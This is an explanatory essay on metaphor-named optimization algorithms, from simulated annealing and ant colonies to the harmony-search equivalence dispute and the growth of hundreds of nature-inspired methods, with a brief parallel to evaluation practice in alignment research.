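# Metaphor-named algorithms in metaheuristics research and what alignment research can learn from them

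## What metaheuristics are, and the early metaphors that brought new ideas (1960s to 1990s)

A metaheuristic is a general recipe for building methods that search for good, but not provably best, solutions to many kinds of problem. Planners and engineers use metaheuristics when a problem has too many possible solutions to check one by one, as in routing vans, wiring circuits or scheduling a factory. Several of the oldest take their vocabulary from nature: simulated annealing from the slow cooling of metal, genetic algorithms from heredity, and ant colony optimization from the trails of foraging ants. These early metaphors brought ideas that were new to optimization. After about 2000, researchers drew on wolves, whales, cuckoos and jazz musicians, and Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo report in *Beyond metaphors* that more than 500 metaphor-based algorithms had been published by 2026. Critics,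 including these three, argue that most of the later algorithms repeat older methods in new words, and that their good results came from weak competitors and easy test problems.

Named methods have also multiplied in alignment research, a younger field that works on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Much of this work concerns language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues, which enables them to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Researchers give new names to new ways of training, inspecting and restricting these models, and usually report that each one outperforms its predecessors. How far to believe such results depends on what is new in the method and how hard the comparison was, and optimization researchers have argued over both questions for decades.

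### Exact methods, heuristics and metaheuristics

A van must leave a depot on a straight road, visit four customers, and return. Two customers are to the east, at 1 km and 5 km, and two are to the west, at 2 km and 10 km. There are 24 possible orders, or 12 if a route and its reverse count as one, and a computer can quickly measure them all. Measuring every order is an exact method, meaning that it finds the shortest trip and proves that no shorter one exists. Here the shortest trip is 30 km, which the driver gets by finishing the eastern side before turning west.

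With 20 customers there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ loops, and a computer that measured a billion of them every second would need 38 years. Good exact methods avoid most of this work by proving that whole groups of solutions cannot contain the best one (Sörensen, 2013, *Metaheuristics*). The field's classic test case is the travelling salesman problem, which is to plan the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) noted in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* that every exact method then known for this problem still required computing effort that grew exponentially with the number of cities.

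A heuristic looks for a good solution without proving that it is the best. The driver might always go to the nearest customer not yet served, visiting the one 1 km east of home, then those 2 km west, 5 km east and 10 km west, before returning. This takes no planning, and the trip is 36 km long. A second heuristic can then improve the route by reversing the order of the two middle customers, which shortens it to 30 km. Researchers call a small change of this kind a move, and a method that keeps making moves as long as they help is a local search. It stops at a local optimum, a solution that no single move improves, even if a much better one is several moves away.

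Both heuristics are for routes. A metaheuristic is a more general set of ideas that a designer can use to build a heuristic for routes, timetables or circuit layouts. Fred Glover coined the word in 1986, in the paper that introduced tabu search, a method that lists recent changes and temporarily forbids the search from undoing them. Sörensen compares a metaheuristic to a style of cooking, such as French or Cajun, and a finished program to one cook's recipe for spaghetti carbonara. In his view, asking whether tabu search is better than simulated annealing is therefore like asking whether Chinese cooking is better than French. Confusingly, the field uses "metaheuristic" for both the set of ideas and the finished program.

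Comparing such programs requires a few more terms. The *objective function* gives each candidate solution a number that the search tries to minimize or maximize, such as the length of the van's trip. Some methods keep a single candidate, while others keep a *population*, a set of candidates that they change together. Computing the objective function for one candidate counts as one evaluation, and the *evaluation budget* is the number of evaluations a program may use. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers compare methods, and a *baseline* is the existing method against which they compare a new one. If a new algorithm beat the nearest-customer rule on the four-customer problem with a budget of 12 evaluations, the result would be worthless, because trying all 12 loops also beats the rule.

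### Simulated annealing

Local search gets stuck because it never accepts a worse solution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used an idea from physics to avoid this, and Cerny (1985) did so independently in *Thermodynamical Approach to the Traveling Salesman Problem*. Atoms in a hot material move at random and can leave a poor arrangement. As the material cools slowly, they settle into low-energy arrangements. In the algorithm, a solution corresponds to an arrangement of atoms and the objective function to energy.

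The program starts from any solution, makes a random move and computes Δ, the amount by which the move worsens the objective function. If the new solution is better, the program keeps it. If it is worse, the program keeps it with probability

exp(−Δ/T)

where T, the "temperature", is a number that the user lowers in the course of the run. Suppose a move makes the van's trip 2 km longer. At T = 4 the probability is exp(−2/4) = exp(−0.5), about 0.61, so the program accepts roughly six such moves in ten. At T = 0.5 it is exp(−4), about 0.018, or one in 55. Early in the run the search wanders widely and climbs out of local optima; late in the run it behaves almost like plain local search.

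The exponential is used because it gives the search a known long-run behavior. If T is fixed and a move from solution A to solution B is as likely to be proposed as the move back, the search eventually visits each solution with a frequency proportional to exp(−J/T), where J is that solution's objective value. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) sets out this result, which physicists had relied on since the 1950s, so the analogy supplied working theory as well as vocabulary. For example, a trip 2 km longer than another turns up 61% as often at T = 4 and 1.8% as often at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, nearly all the visits go to the best solutions.

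Cerny's first test had 100 stops spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, so the best route follows the circle and has length 6.28. The random starting route had length 150.9. At T = 0.1 the length settled at around 20. Cerny then lowered T to 0.01 and then to 0.001, and after 25,000 trial moves the program reached 6.28. On 100 stops in a rectangular grid, 50,000 trial moves gave a route of length 103.3, compared with a best possible length of 100.

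In another run, Cerny replaced his standard move, which reversed a whole stretch of the route, with one that only exchanged two stops. With the same acceptance rule and temperatures, the search got stuck at much longer routes, probably because exchanges cannot easily untie a loop. The method's success therefore depended a good deal on the choice of move, which did not come from the acceptance rule. Cerny also acknowledged that the algorithm "could perhaps be proposed without any reference to statistical physics". Dueck and Scheuer supported this in 1990 with threshold accepting, which drops the probabilities and accepts any worsening below a limit that shrinks over time. In *A History of Metaheuristics*, Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover (2017) took it as a demonstration that a powerful general method needs no metaphor.

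### Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms

Methods that imitate evolution are older. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, trace theirs to Germany in the 1960s. The first evolution strategy was very plain: one solution, the parent, produced one randomly changed copy, and the better of the two became the next parent. Later versions keep μ parents and produce λ offspring in each round, or generation. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, describe the steps in ordinary computational terms. After the program has chosen which parents to use, it performs:

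- *recombination*, which builds a new solution from two or more parents, for instance by taking each coordinate from one parent or another, or by averaging them;
- *mutation*, which adds a small random step to the result, usually from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution;
- *survival selection*, which decides what remains for the next generation.

A (μ+λ) strategy keeps the best μ solutions from the μ parents and λ offspring combined. A (μ,λ) strategy discards all the parents and keeps the best μ offspring, so the search can lose its best solution but can also leave a region where it has settled too early. Recombination is optional in most recent versions, but mutation is essential. Mutation usually changes a solution u to u′ = u + N(0, C), where N(0, C) is a random vector with mean zero and the matrix C sets how large the steps are and which directions they tend to take.

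The (μ+1) form makes one offspring per generation and then discards the worst solution among the parents and the offspring. Suppose the task is to minimize x² + y² and the three parents are (3, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2), with values 10, 17 and 8. Recombination takes x from the second parent and y from the third, giving (1, 2). Mutation then adds (0.3, −0.4), producing (1.3, 1.6), which has a value of 4.25. Of the four solutions, (1, 4) has the highest value, so the algorithm discards it. Ingo Rechenberg had proposed this form by 1973, and a critic later equated it with harmony search, a 2001 algorithm described in terms of musicians.

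Genetic algorithms go back to John Holland's 1975 book. According to Sörensen and colleagues, Holland was the first to recognise how much a population and crossover matter. Crossover cuts two solutions and swaps their pieces. For example, cutting 110010 and 001111 in the middle gives 110111 and 001010. The algorithm picks parents, favouring better solutions, then crosses them and changes a few digits at random. It was based on the hypothesis that good solutions contain good parts, or "building blocks", which selection makes more common and crossover combines in one solution. Holland's schema theorem gave this idea a first mathematical form, though later writers doubted how widely it applied.

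Sörensen considers evolution by far the most successful metaphor in optimization, but also sees a drawback in its vocabulary. Solutions became "individuals" or "chromosomes", the objective value became "fitness", and moves became "mutations", so researchers from elsewhere in optimization had to learn new words for things they already knew.

### Ant colonies and particle swarms

Ants walking at random leave trails of a chemical called pheromone, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. If one way round an obstacle is shorter, ants complete it sooner, so its trail grows faster and more ants choose it. Biologists had studied this behavior before any optimization algorithm used it. According to *Ant colony optimization*, the main inspiration for the ant-based method was a mathematical model of foraging by Deneubourg and co-workers.

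*The Ant System* (Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni, 1996) illustrates the effect with a fork where 30 artificial ants arrive from each side at every time step. One branch has length 1 and the other length 2. The first 30 ants at each end split evenly, 15 to each branch. When the next 30 arrive, the short branch has a trail of 30, because ants from the far side have already come through, and the long branch has a trail of 15. On average, 20 of the new ants take the short branch and 10 take the long one, and the gap keeps widening.

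For the travelling salesman problem each "ant" is a routine that builds one complete tour, town by town. It moves from town i to an unvisited town j with a probability proportional to

τ(i,j)^α · (1/d(i,j))^β

where τ(i,j) is the amount of pheromone on the link, d(i,j) is its length, and α and β set how much each of the two counts. When all the tours are complete, the program multiplies every τ by a number ρ below 1, so that old trails fade, and then every ant adds Q/L to each link it used, where L is the length of its tour and Q is a constant. With Q = 100, a tour of 50 km adds 2 to each of its links and a tour of 100 km adds 1.

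Pheromone is a shared memory, stored as a table of numbers that records which links have belonged to good tours and that the ants use to build every later tour. When α is 0, the table has no effect and the algorithm becomes a randomised version of the driver's nearest-customer rule. Dorigo and colleagues departed from the biology wherever it was unhelpful. Their ants remember the towns they have visited and can see distances, which real ants cannot do because they are almost blind.

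Particle swarm optimization (PSO) began as an attempt to animate a flock of birds. In 1995 Kennedy and Eberhart, in *Particle Swarm Optimization*, a social psychologist and an electrical engineer, described how the animation turned into an optimizer. Each member of the swarm, a "particle", is a candidate solution that moves through the space of possible solutions. In what has become the standard form, which Camacho-Villalón and colleagues give in their 2022 paper, every particle updates its velocity and then its position:

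v(t+1) = ω·v(t) + φ₁·a(t) ⊙ (p(t) − x(t)) + φ₂·b(t) ⊙ (l(t) − x(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x(t) is the particle's position at step t, that is, the candidate solution itself, and v(t) is its velocity, the step it has just taken.
- p(t) is the best position this particle has found so far.
- l(t) is the best position that any particle in its neighbourhood has found. If every particle counts as every other's neighbour, l(t) is the best position of the whole swarm.
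- ω, the inertia weight, sets how much of the old velocity carries over.
- φ₁ and φ₂, the acceleration coefficients, set the strength of the pull toward p(t) and toward l(t).
- a(t) and b(t) are vectors of fresh random numbers, usually between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

For example, a particle with a single coordinate might be at x = 10 with velocity v = 2, while its own best position is 8 and its neighbourhood's best is 4. If ω = 0.7, φ₁ = φ₂ = 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.4 and 0.6, the new velocity is 0.7 × 2 + 1.5 × 0.4 × (8 − 10) + 1.5 × 0.6 × (4 − 10) = 1.4 − 1.2 − 5.4 = −5.2, and the particle moves to 10 − 5.2 = 4.8.

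Kennedy and Eberhart's own version had no ω, and both coefficients were 2. They arrived at it by removing parts of the animation, which included a random disturbance named "craziness" and a rule that each bird copied its nearest neighbour's velocity. The search worked just as well without the craziness and ran slightly faster without the copying, although the result no longer looked like a flock. Other parts were necessary. When they removed the old velocity from the formula, the algorithm became poor at finding the best solution overall, and when they merged the two pulls into one, the swarm converged on the midpoint whether or not it was a good solution. After these tests, they could write that the algorithm "stands without metaphorical support". Few people who later designed animal algorithms have tested their own metaphors as severely.

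*Beyond metaphors* names evolutionary algorithms, simulated annealing and ant colony optimization as the cases where nature led to truly new methods. Dorigo, one of its three authors, co-invented ant colony optimization, so he has a stake in that judgment. But Sörensen, whose article attacks the whole fashion for metaphors, also credits the same three with at least some new ideas. One can state each contribution without the metaphor. Evolutionary algorithms recombine the members of a population, simulated annealing accepts some worsening but less over time, and ant colony optimization keeps a shared record of which components occur in good solutions.

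### What the general methods could not do

For a while, theory made it seem possible to build an optimizer that worked on any problem without knowledge of the problem. Laarhoven and Aarts reported in 1987 that, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that simulated annealing finds the best solution approaches 100%. The building-block hypothesis raised similar hopes for genetic algorithms. According to Sörensen, the hope of a general optimizer had faded by the second half of the 1990s.

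The annealing theorem failed as a practical guide because of the time it requires. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis present its sharpest form, which Bruce Hajek proved in 1988. Let d* be the greatest worsening the search must accept to get from any local optimum to a best solution. If the temperature at step t is d/log t, annealing converges if and only if d is at least d*. Suppose the van's route must lengthen by as much as 10 km, so that d* = 10. With d = 10, the temperature falls to 4 after about 12 steps, to 0.5 after about 485 million, and to 0.25 only after more than 10¹⁷. Practitioners instead multiply the temperature by a fixed factor below 1 at each stage, which cools far too fast for the theorem to apply.

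The bounds on the speed of convergence are no more useful. Their constants are often larger than the number of possible solutions, so, as Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out, the analysis cannot even show that annealing is faster than checking every solution. For extremely long runs, the guarantee is better for a random walk, which accepts every move. Annealing may still be a good method, but the proof is not a reason to choose it on a finite computer.

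Annealing had mixed results in practice. Johnson and colleagues ran the most thorough trials of the time, which Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis summarise. In dividing a network into two parts, annealing did at best about 5% better than the strongest traditional methods given equal computing time. It did well on sparse networks but worse than the traditional methods on some structured ones. In colouring networks, it matched the best specialised heuristic but took considerably longer. On the travelling salesman problem, it beat repeated local search with simple moves but consistently lost to Lin and Kernighan's 1973 algorithm, which decides as it runs how many links of the route to change at once. Whether annealing looks effective on that problem therefore depends on the baseline.

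In genetic algorithms, building blocks help only if the problem has them and crossover does not keep breaking them up. Crossover can easily break up routes. For example, if the routes A-B-C-D and C-D-A-B are crossed at the middle, one offspring is A-B-A-B, which visits two customers twice and never visits the other two. To avoid this, the designer has to invent a crossover that suits routes, so the method then depends on knowledge of the problem.

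Sörensen and colleagues conclude that a method which exploits the structure of its problem will almost always beat one that treats the problem as a black box, whichever metaheuristic the designer starts from. Dorigo and colleagues had conceded this in 1996 about their ant algorithm, simulated annealing and tabu search. They defended such general methods by arguing that standard problems have variants to which the best specialised algorithm does not apply, such as a travelling salesman problem in which the distance from A to B differs from the distance back. This is a sound argument for keeping general methods as a fallback, but it gives little reason to want many of them.

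New ones still kept coming, and not only from nature. Two successors of threshold accepting, the great deluge method and record-to-record travel, differed from it only in the rule for accepting a new solution, but researchers treated each as a separate method. In a 1997 book on tabu search, Glover and Manuel Laguna made fun of the search for inspiration. They observed that bees build excellent hives, divide their labour, navigate and communicate, so it was perhaps surprising that nobody had yet based one of the "new" problem-solving methods on them.

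Sato and Hagiwara presented a "bee system" that same year. Nakrani and Tovey's bees optimization algorithm followed in 2004, Karaboga's artificial bee colony in 2005, and Haddad and colleagues' honey bee mating algorithm in 2006.

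## Harmony search and the first proof of equivalence (2001 to 2015)

Zong Woo Geem, Joong Hoon Kim and G. V. Loganathan introduced harmony search in 2001, between the first bee algorithm and the later ones, with a vocabulary drawn from jazz musicians improvising together. In 2010 Dennis Weyland argued, in *A Rigorous Analysis of the Harmony Search Algorithm*, that it was a special case of the (μ+1) evolution strategy, which dates from 1973. The algorithm is short enough for a reader to check this by hand. Geem replied in print, so readers can see what a claim of equivalence settles and what it leaves open.

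### How harmony search works

Musicians look for a perfect harmony much as an optimizer looks for the best solution, according to Yang (2010), in *Harmony Search as a Metaheuristic Algorithm*, a chapter that praises the method. Each variable in the problem corresponds to one note. The program begins by filling a "harmony memory" with random solutions, and then repeats three steps:

1. It builds a new solution one variable at a time. For each variable, it copies the value from a randomly chosen solution in the memory with probability HMCR, the harmony memory consideration rate. Otherwise it draws a random value from the whole allowed range.
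2. Whenever it has copied a value, it changes that value slightly with probability PAR, the pitch adjustment rate.
3. It computes the objective function for the finished solution. If the result is better than the worst solution in the memory, the new solution takes that one's place.

The program chooses each variable's value separately, so a solution with ten variables can contain values from ten different predecessors. The musical terms translate as follows.

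| Harmony search | Plain meaning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Candidate solution | Individual |
| Note, or pitch | Value of one variable | Value of one variable |
| Harmony memory | Stored set of solutions | Population of μ parents |
| Improvisation | Building a new solution | Recombination and mutation |
| Pitch adjustment | Small change to a copied value | Small mutation |
| Random selection | Fresh value from the allowed range | Large mutation |
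| Sounding better | Having a better objective value | Having better fitness |

Sörensen also found the metaphor itself weak. Musicians do not draw notes from a uniform distribution, and the harmony memory has no counterpart in real life. Papers on harmony search also kept the biological term "fitness", and one described a solution that "sounds better (under the fitness criterion)".

### Weyland's argument

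A (μ+1) evolution strategy makes one new solution per round, and the designer chooses how recombination and mutation work. In the version that matches harmony search, recombination takes each variable from a randomly chosen parent. Mutation then makes a small change to the variable with probability p₁ and replaces it with a random value from the allowed range with probability p₂. Weyland set p₁ = PAR and p₂ = 1 − HMCR.

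*The Firefighter Algorithm* (2024), which presents a more recent metaphor-based algorithm, gives HMCR = 0.9 and PAR = 0.3 as settings for harmony search. With these numbers, a single variable can turn out in three ways:

- The program copies the value and leaves it unchanged, with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.
- It copies the value and adjusts it, with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
- It draws a random value, with probability 0.10.

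The evolution strategy first copies a value by recombination, then makes a small change to it with probability p₁ = 0.3, and finally replaces it with a random value with probability p₂ = 0.1. The copied value therefore survives unchanged with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, survives with a small change with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and is replaced with probability 0.10. Harmony search decides whether to use a random value first and the evolution strategy decides this last, but the resulting probabilities are the same.

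The rest of the procedure matches too. Every stored solution is equally likely to supply a value, and the designer can use the same distribution for the small changes in both programs. Harmony search replaces the worst solution in its memory if the new one is better, which amounts to keeping the best μ of μ+1 solutions. The two programs therefore have the same chance of reaching any given next population from the same current one. This holds in every round, so their results have the same distribution however long they run.

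The earlier example of an evolution strategy, in which (1.3, 1.6) replaced (1, 4), also works as a round of harmony search with the same arithmetic. The program copies one note from each of two harmonies, adjusts both pitches and drops the worst harmony.

Weyland also concluded that, on any problem, the best evolution strategy performs at least as well as the best version of harmony search. Every version of harmony search is an evolution strategy, so the lowest average objective value reached by any evolution strategy cannot be higher than the lowest reached by harmony search.

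A well-tuned harmony search can beat a badly tuned evolution strategy, and a paper reporting such a win does not contradict Weyland's proof. The proof does rule out crediting the win to something that evolution strategies cannot do, since the winning program is itself an evolution strategy. *Salp Swarm Optimization* (Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues, 2021) read the proof too strongly. It took Weyland to have proved "beyond any doubt" that harmony search cannot outperform evolution strategies, and criticised later papers for still claiming that it does.

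### The evidence from experiments

Even as an old algorithm under a new name, harmony search might have used settings that happened to work well, and good experiments could have shown this. Weyland therefore also reviewed the published tests of harmony search. Most used a single instance of a problem, such as one particular network or timetable, with few variables. They compared harmony search with one or two other methods, or with none, and did not use statistical tests.

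Each of these habits makes a good result easier to get. With only one instance, an author can adjust the settings until they suit it, and nobody learns whether they suit another. With few variables, almost any sensible search finds a good solution. And because these programs make random choices, their results vary from run to run. Suppose two methods are equally good, and an author runs the old one once and the new one five times, changing the settings slightly in ways that don't affect performance. If the author reports only the best of the five runs, the new method will win five times out of six. A statistical test on repeated runs, with equal effort spent on both methods, would guard against this.

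The audit implies that the many favourable reports available in 2010 could not show whether harmony search performed better than older, related algorithms. It does not establish that harmony search performs badly.

### Geem's reply

Within months, Geem (2010) argued in *Research Commentary* that the two methods differ because each is unique, that an algorithm survives because of its performance and not its novelty, and that Weyland's paper was biased toward a predetermined conclusion.

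Geem supported the first claim by pointing to the methods' origins. Evolution strategies were a tool for continuous variables, such as a length or a temperature, and used standard deviations to set their random steps. Harmony search was meant for discrete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, and used no statistical information. The origins do differ, but that does not make them different algorithms, because either program can make a "small change" by moving to the next available pipe size or by shifting a value by 0.01. Harmony search papers have also used continuous variables. Sörensen quotes one that draws notes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π.

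Geem also objected to the (μ+1) form itself. Wikipedia described strategies in which one parent has several offspring, the opposite of harmony search, but Geem could not find the (μ+1) form there and thought it "appears not popular". Sörensen quoted the remark about Wikipedia as an admission that harmony search's inventor did not know the literature. Geem did admit to knowing little about evolution strategies, but the reply went further than a reader of Sörensen might suppose. Geem went on to read Beyer and Schwefel's survey, found a brief description of the (μ+1) form there, and objected more precisely that the program it describes picks two parents at random and recombines them, which harmony search never does.

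This is Geem's best point. A program that always uses two parents cannot take ten variables from ten different solutions. But evolution strategies also allow recombination among more than two parents, and the difference disappears when all μ parents are available. So Weyland's claim that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies still holds. Sörensen makes the stronger claim that Geem and colleagues reinvented a method published almost 30 years earlier. If the 1973 version used only two parents, that claim needs some qualification, because they reinvented a close variant of the method.

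Geem also objected by analogy. Haydn and Mozart can be hard to tell apart because they share structures such as the sonata, and one could alter the liturgy of one Christian denomination until it became that of another, but this would not make the two the same. Geem suspected that Weyland had similarly "tweaked" one algorithm into the other. Weyland did have to choose particular operators for recombination and mutation, which raises the question of how much freedom a framework can have before calling something a special case of it becomes empty. If "evolution strategy" covered any method that changes a set of solutions at random, nearly every metaheuristic would be one. Harmony search is much closer to an evolution strategy than that. It copies values from parents, changes them slightly and discards the worst solution, all of which are ordinary operations in evolution strategies. The occasional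 fresh random value is its least typical part, and an author who believed in it could have presented and tested it as a new mutation operator.

Geem's second claim, about performance, is reasonable in itself. An engineer who needs a cheaper bridge has no reason to care whether the algorithm is original. But the claim needs evidence of good performance, and the experiments Weyland had examined were too weak to provide it. The charge of bias matters less, because anyone can check the equivalence, whatever Weyland's motives were. Bias could still have affected which experiments Weyland examined and how harshly.

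### Growth, a second proof and a later defence

The criticism did not slow the use of the algorithm. Weyland searched Google Scholar for "harmony search" in 2010 and found somewhat over 500 results. When Sörensen repeated the search two years later, he found almost 3,000. Search results are a crude measure of use, since they include critics and passing mentions, but the increase suggests that use was not declining. Sörensen attributed much of the growth to Geem's active promotion, which included an extensive website.

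*A critical analysis of the harmony search algorithm* (Weyland, 2015) gave a formal proof that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies. Weyland also repeated the conclusion about performance and judged that more than a decade of research on harmony search had produced no other novelty and no significant contribution to the study of heuristics. Weyland saw no reason for harmony search to exist as a separate framework.

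The article's subtitle is *How not to solve sudoku*. Geem had reported solving a sudoku with harmony search, and, as Castelli and colleagues recount, Weyland found the result flawed in theory and practice and showed that the algorithm could not solve the puzzle. Sudoku is an odd test for a metaheuristic because it normally has a single correct solution, a nearly correct grid is useless, and a simple exact program that fills in digits and backtracks after a contradiction solves ordinary puzzles almost at once. Some arithmetic suggests why harmony search would struggle. With 50 empty cells and HMCR at 0.9, the chance that a new grid contains no randomly drawn digit is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200. Nearly every attempt therefore disturbs some cells at random, including cells that were already right. Raising HMCR reduces the disturbance but also gives the program fewer chances to introduce a digit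 that the memory lacks.

Researchers even continued to apply harmony search to sudoku. In 2018 Assif Assad and Kusum Deep published *Harmony search based memetic algorithms for solving sudoku*, which combined harmony search with local improvement and cited Weyland's article. Other researchers accepted the criticism. In *Metaheuristics "In the Large"* (2020), Swan, Adriaensen and colleagues gave Weyland's argument as an example of how metaphors can lead people to reinvent or rename well-understood mechanisms. In 2021 Castelli and colleagues still described harmony search as widely used.

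Geem joined two specialists in structural engineering in a second defence of harmony search. In *Metaheuristics in structural optimization and discussions on harmony search algorithm*, Saka, Hasançebi and Geem (2016) again maintained that harmony search and evolution strategies have different structures. They argued more broadly that the choice of metaphor does not matter as long as designers get efficient and robust tools. Critics of metaphors could agree, but if the metaphor does not matter, it gives no reason to treat harmony search as a separate method. The case for harmony search then depends on whether it works better than simpler tools.

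### A test in Geem's own field

Geem's main research area was the design of water distribution networks, where engineers have a practical use for such tools. Martinho, Melo and Sörensen (2020), in *An enhanced simulation-based iterated local search metaheuristic for gravity fed water distribution*, describe the problem. The designer has a map of reservoirs, customers and possible pipes, and must choose a type for each pipe. Wider pipes cost more per metre, while narrow ones lose more pressure to friction. The aim is to minimize

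cost = sum over all pipes of (price per metre × length)

while every customer still gets enough water at sufficient pressure. Changing one pipe can alter the flow throughout the network, so a program usually has to run a hydraulic simulation for each candidate design. A network of only eight pipes, with 14 types to choose from, already has 14⁸ designs, or about 1.5 billion.

*Optimisation of gravity-fed water distribution network design* (De Corte and Sörensen, 2013) reviewed the many metaheuristics that researchers had tried on this problem and compared their results. The methods included genetic algorithms, simulated annealing, shuffled frog leaping, an immune algorithm and a hybrid of harmony search with particle swarms. Most did well on the available test networks. According to Sörensen's account of the review, this meant little because the inventors had tested their methods on three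 or four very small networks, and none of the methods could outperform a simple constructive heuristic, a rule that builds one design step by step. Sörensen says this heuristic can be described in a single paragraph, while the most complicated metaheuristic took almost seven pages.

Elaborate methods might have advantages that appear only on larger networks, but the published tests used small ones and so gave no evidence of such advantages. In *Generation of synthetic water distribution networks*, De Corte and Sörensen accepted that the standard networks were useful for demonstrating a method, but considered them insufficient for scientific conclusions about its quality. They built HydroGen, a program that generates artificial networks for harder tests.

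De Corte and Sörensen also offered an alternative in *An iterated local search algorithm for water distribution network design optimization* (2016). Their algorithm starts from a complete design and makes one pipe narrower at a time. When it can make no further improvement, it disturbs the design and starts reducing again. They chose its settings by testing all combinations of the values they were considering. They reported that it did at least as well as the best published methods, with a much simpler structure, and that it also performed well on a broad set of the harder HydroGen networks. This is weaker evidence than an outside comparison, because they were judging their own algorithm on networks from their own generator. But they claimed only to match the elaborate methods on the existing tests, which was enough to put the burden of proof on anyone proposing a more complicated design.

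Martinho and colleagues note that in 2019 Caballero and Ravagnani used exact methods to solve small networks, of up to 34 pipes, to proven optimality. On those networks, a new metaheuristic can match the known minimum cost or reach it sooner, but it cannot find a cheaper design.

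## How hundreds of named algorithms came to be published (2004 to 2026)

Sörensen lists algorithms from the same decade as harmony search that are based on fruit flies, termites, fireflies and glow worms, and considers the differences between them marginal at best. In 2014 a paper on "cat swarm optimisation" prompted Felipe Campelo and Claus Aranha to start a humorous online catalogue of such methods, the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary. Critics of the field now regularly cite the catalogue to show how fast the methods multiplied.

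### Counting the algorithms

Campelo and Aranha's *Lessons from the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary* reports that researchers published a few metaphor-based methods a year between 2000 and 2008, more than one a month from 2009 to 2013, and about two a month after 2014. The later ones drew on sharks, zombies, volleyball, reincarnation and interior design. By late 2021 their catalogue had over 260 entries, with tens of others waiting for validation. Recorded numbers dropped in 2020, which Campelo and Aranha attribute to delays in finding new papers.

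*EC Bestiary* (Campelo and Aranha, 2018) explains that the founders began by collecting particularly absurd examples and that other researchers also submit entries. The catalogue therefore depends on what its contributors notice, and it can easily miss an algorithm with a dull name in a little-read journal. Some inventors ask to be listed, despite the site's mocking tone. Oskay's *When Optimization Meets Clickbait* points out that the Bestiary lists well-tested classics alongside doubtful entries, so the total is not a count of bad algorithms.

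Other lists are longer. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2022) tabulated more than 500 algorithms in *Performance assessment and exhaustive listing of 500+ nature inspired metaheuristic algorithms*. *An exhaustive review of the metaheuristic algorithms for search and optimization* tracked about 540 and dated over 350 of them to the preceding decade, or about three a month. Either the Bestiary missed about a third of the new methods in those years, or the longer lists included some that it would have left out, such as methods without a metaphor. A sympathetic overview, *Nature-Inspired Algorithms in Optimization* (2024), counted only more than 200, including variants, but called its own survey incomplete.

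Camacho-Villalón and colleagues took the newest figure, published in 2026, from Ma's list and the September 2025 version of the Bestiary, so it is a minimum. They also report that the number has kept growing steadily. At two a month, about 75 more algorithms would have appeared between Ma's list and their article.

These lists count names, and two names can belong to one method. In *Comprehensive Taxonomies of Nature- and Bio-inspired Optimization* (2020), Molina, Poyatos and colleagues sorted more than 300 algorithms by their inspiration and, separately, by how they generate new solutions. Swarms and other animal groups had inspired 47% of them, physics and chemistry 19%, and human society 12%. The second sorting showed that more than a third were versions of classical algorithms. If the same share held for a list of 500, at most about 330 would remain after removing those versions. This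 estimate is rough because Molina and colleagues chose algorithms partly for their citations and influence, and obscure ones may be more or less original.

### What a new name brings its author

Critics have counted papers, citations and places of publication, but they have mostly inferred the reasons for these numbers from their own experience as authors, reviewers and editors.

They agree most that researchers were rewarded for novelty. Sörensen suspects that the acclaim for early metaphor-based methods led many people to hope for similar acclaim. People within the nature-inspired field have made this complaint too. *A Brief Review of Nature-Inspired Algorithms for Optimization* (2013) observed that some researchers invent algorithms "for the sake of publications" and advised against encouraging "grass, sky, or ocean algorithms".

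Better measurements of this pressure come from biology and medicine. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, cite a study of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, in which the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 25 times as frequent in abstracts between 1974 and 2014. They also cite figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had published 12.5 papers on average in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Optimization researchers probably face similar competition, but these figures do not show how strong it is.

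Citations are easier to measure. On 6 June 2022, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues found 8,468 citations on Google Scholar for the grey wolf optimizer, published in 2014, and 5,407 for the whale optimization algorithm, published in 2016. The total for these two and the moth-flame, firefly, bat and antlion algorithms was 27,865. By 1 February 2024, the wolf and whale papers had 11,382 and 8,099 citations in Exaly's *Seyedali Mirjalili* (2024), a list of publications by Mirjalili, who co-wrote both. The two databases count citations differently, so the difference between these figures does not measure growth exactly.

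Both papers appeared in *Advances in Engineering Software*. In Exaly's ranking of that journal's most cited articles, the top six are about algorithms named after wolves, whales, salps, antlions, grasshoppers and the Big Bang. jMetal, a software package for building and comparing metaheuristics, is seventh with 906 citations. Scopus, another database, shows 17 citations for Campelo and Aranha's critique. The critique's publication years later and Scopus's narrower coverage than Google Scholar's can hardly explain a gap of several hundredfold.

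Citations also attract more citations. Campelo and Aranha observe that when engineers need an optimizer and face hundreds of strange names, they often choose the one they see most frequently. Surveys can reinforce this habit. *A survey on pioneering metaheuristic algorithms between 2019 and 2024* (2025) used citation counts as one of its criteria for picking out 23 influential new algorithms.

Some authors have published several metaphor-named algorithms. The six names that appear most often in the Bestiary have six to ten methods each, and at least 40 names have two or more. A program collected the names from publication records, so it may have merged two people who share a name or split one person who signs in different ways. Campelo and Aranha think such careers make metaphor-based papers look like a low-effort, low-risk way to succeed. However, the six leading names account for fewer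 than 60 of the roughly 260 entries, so any explanation has to cover the many people who invented only one or two algorithms.

### Where the papers appear

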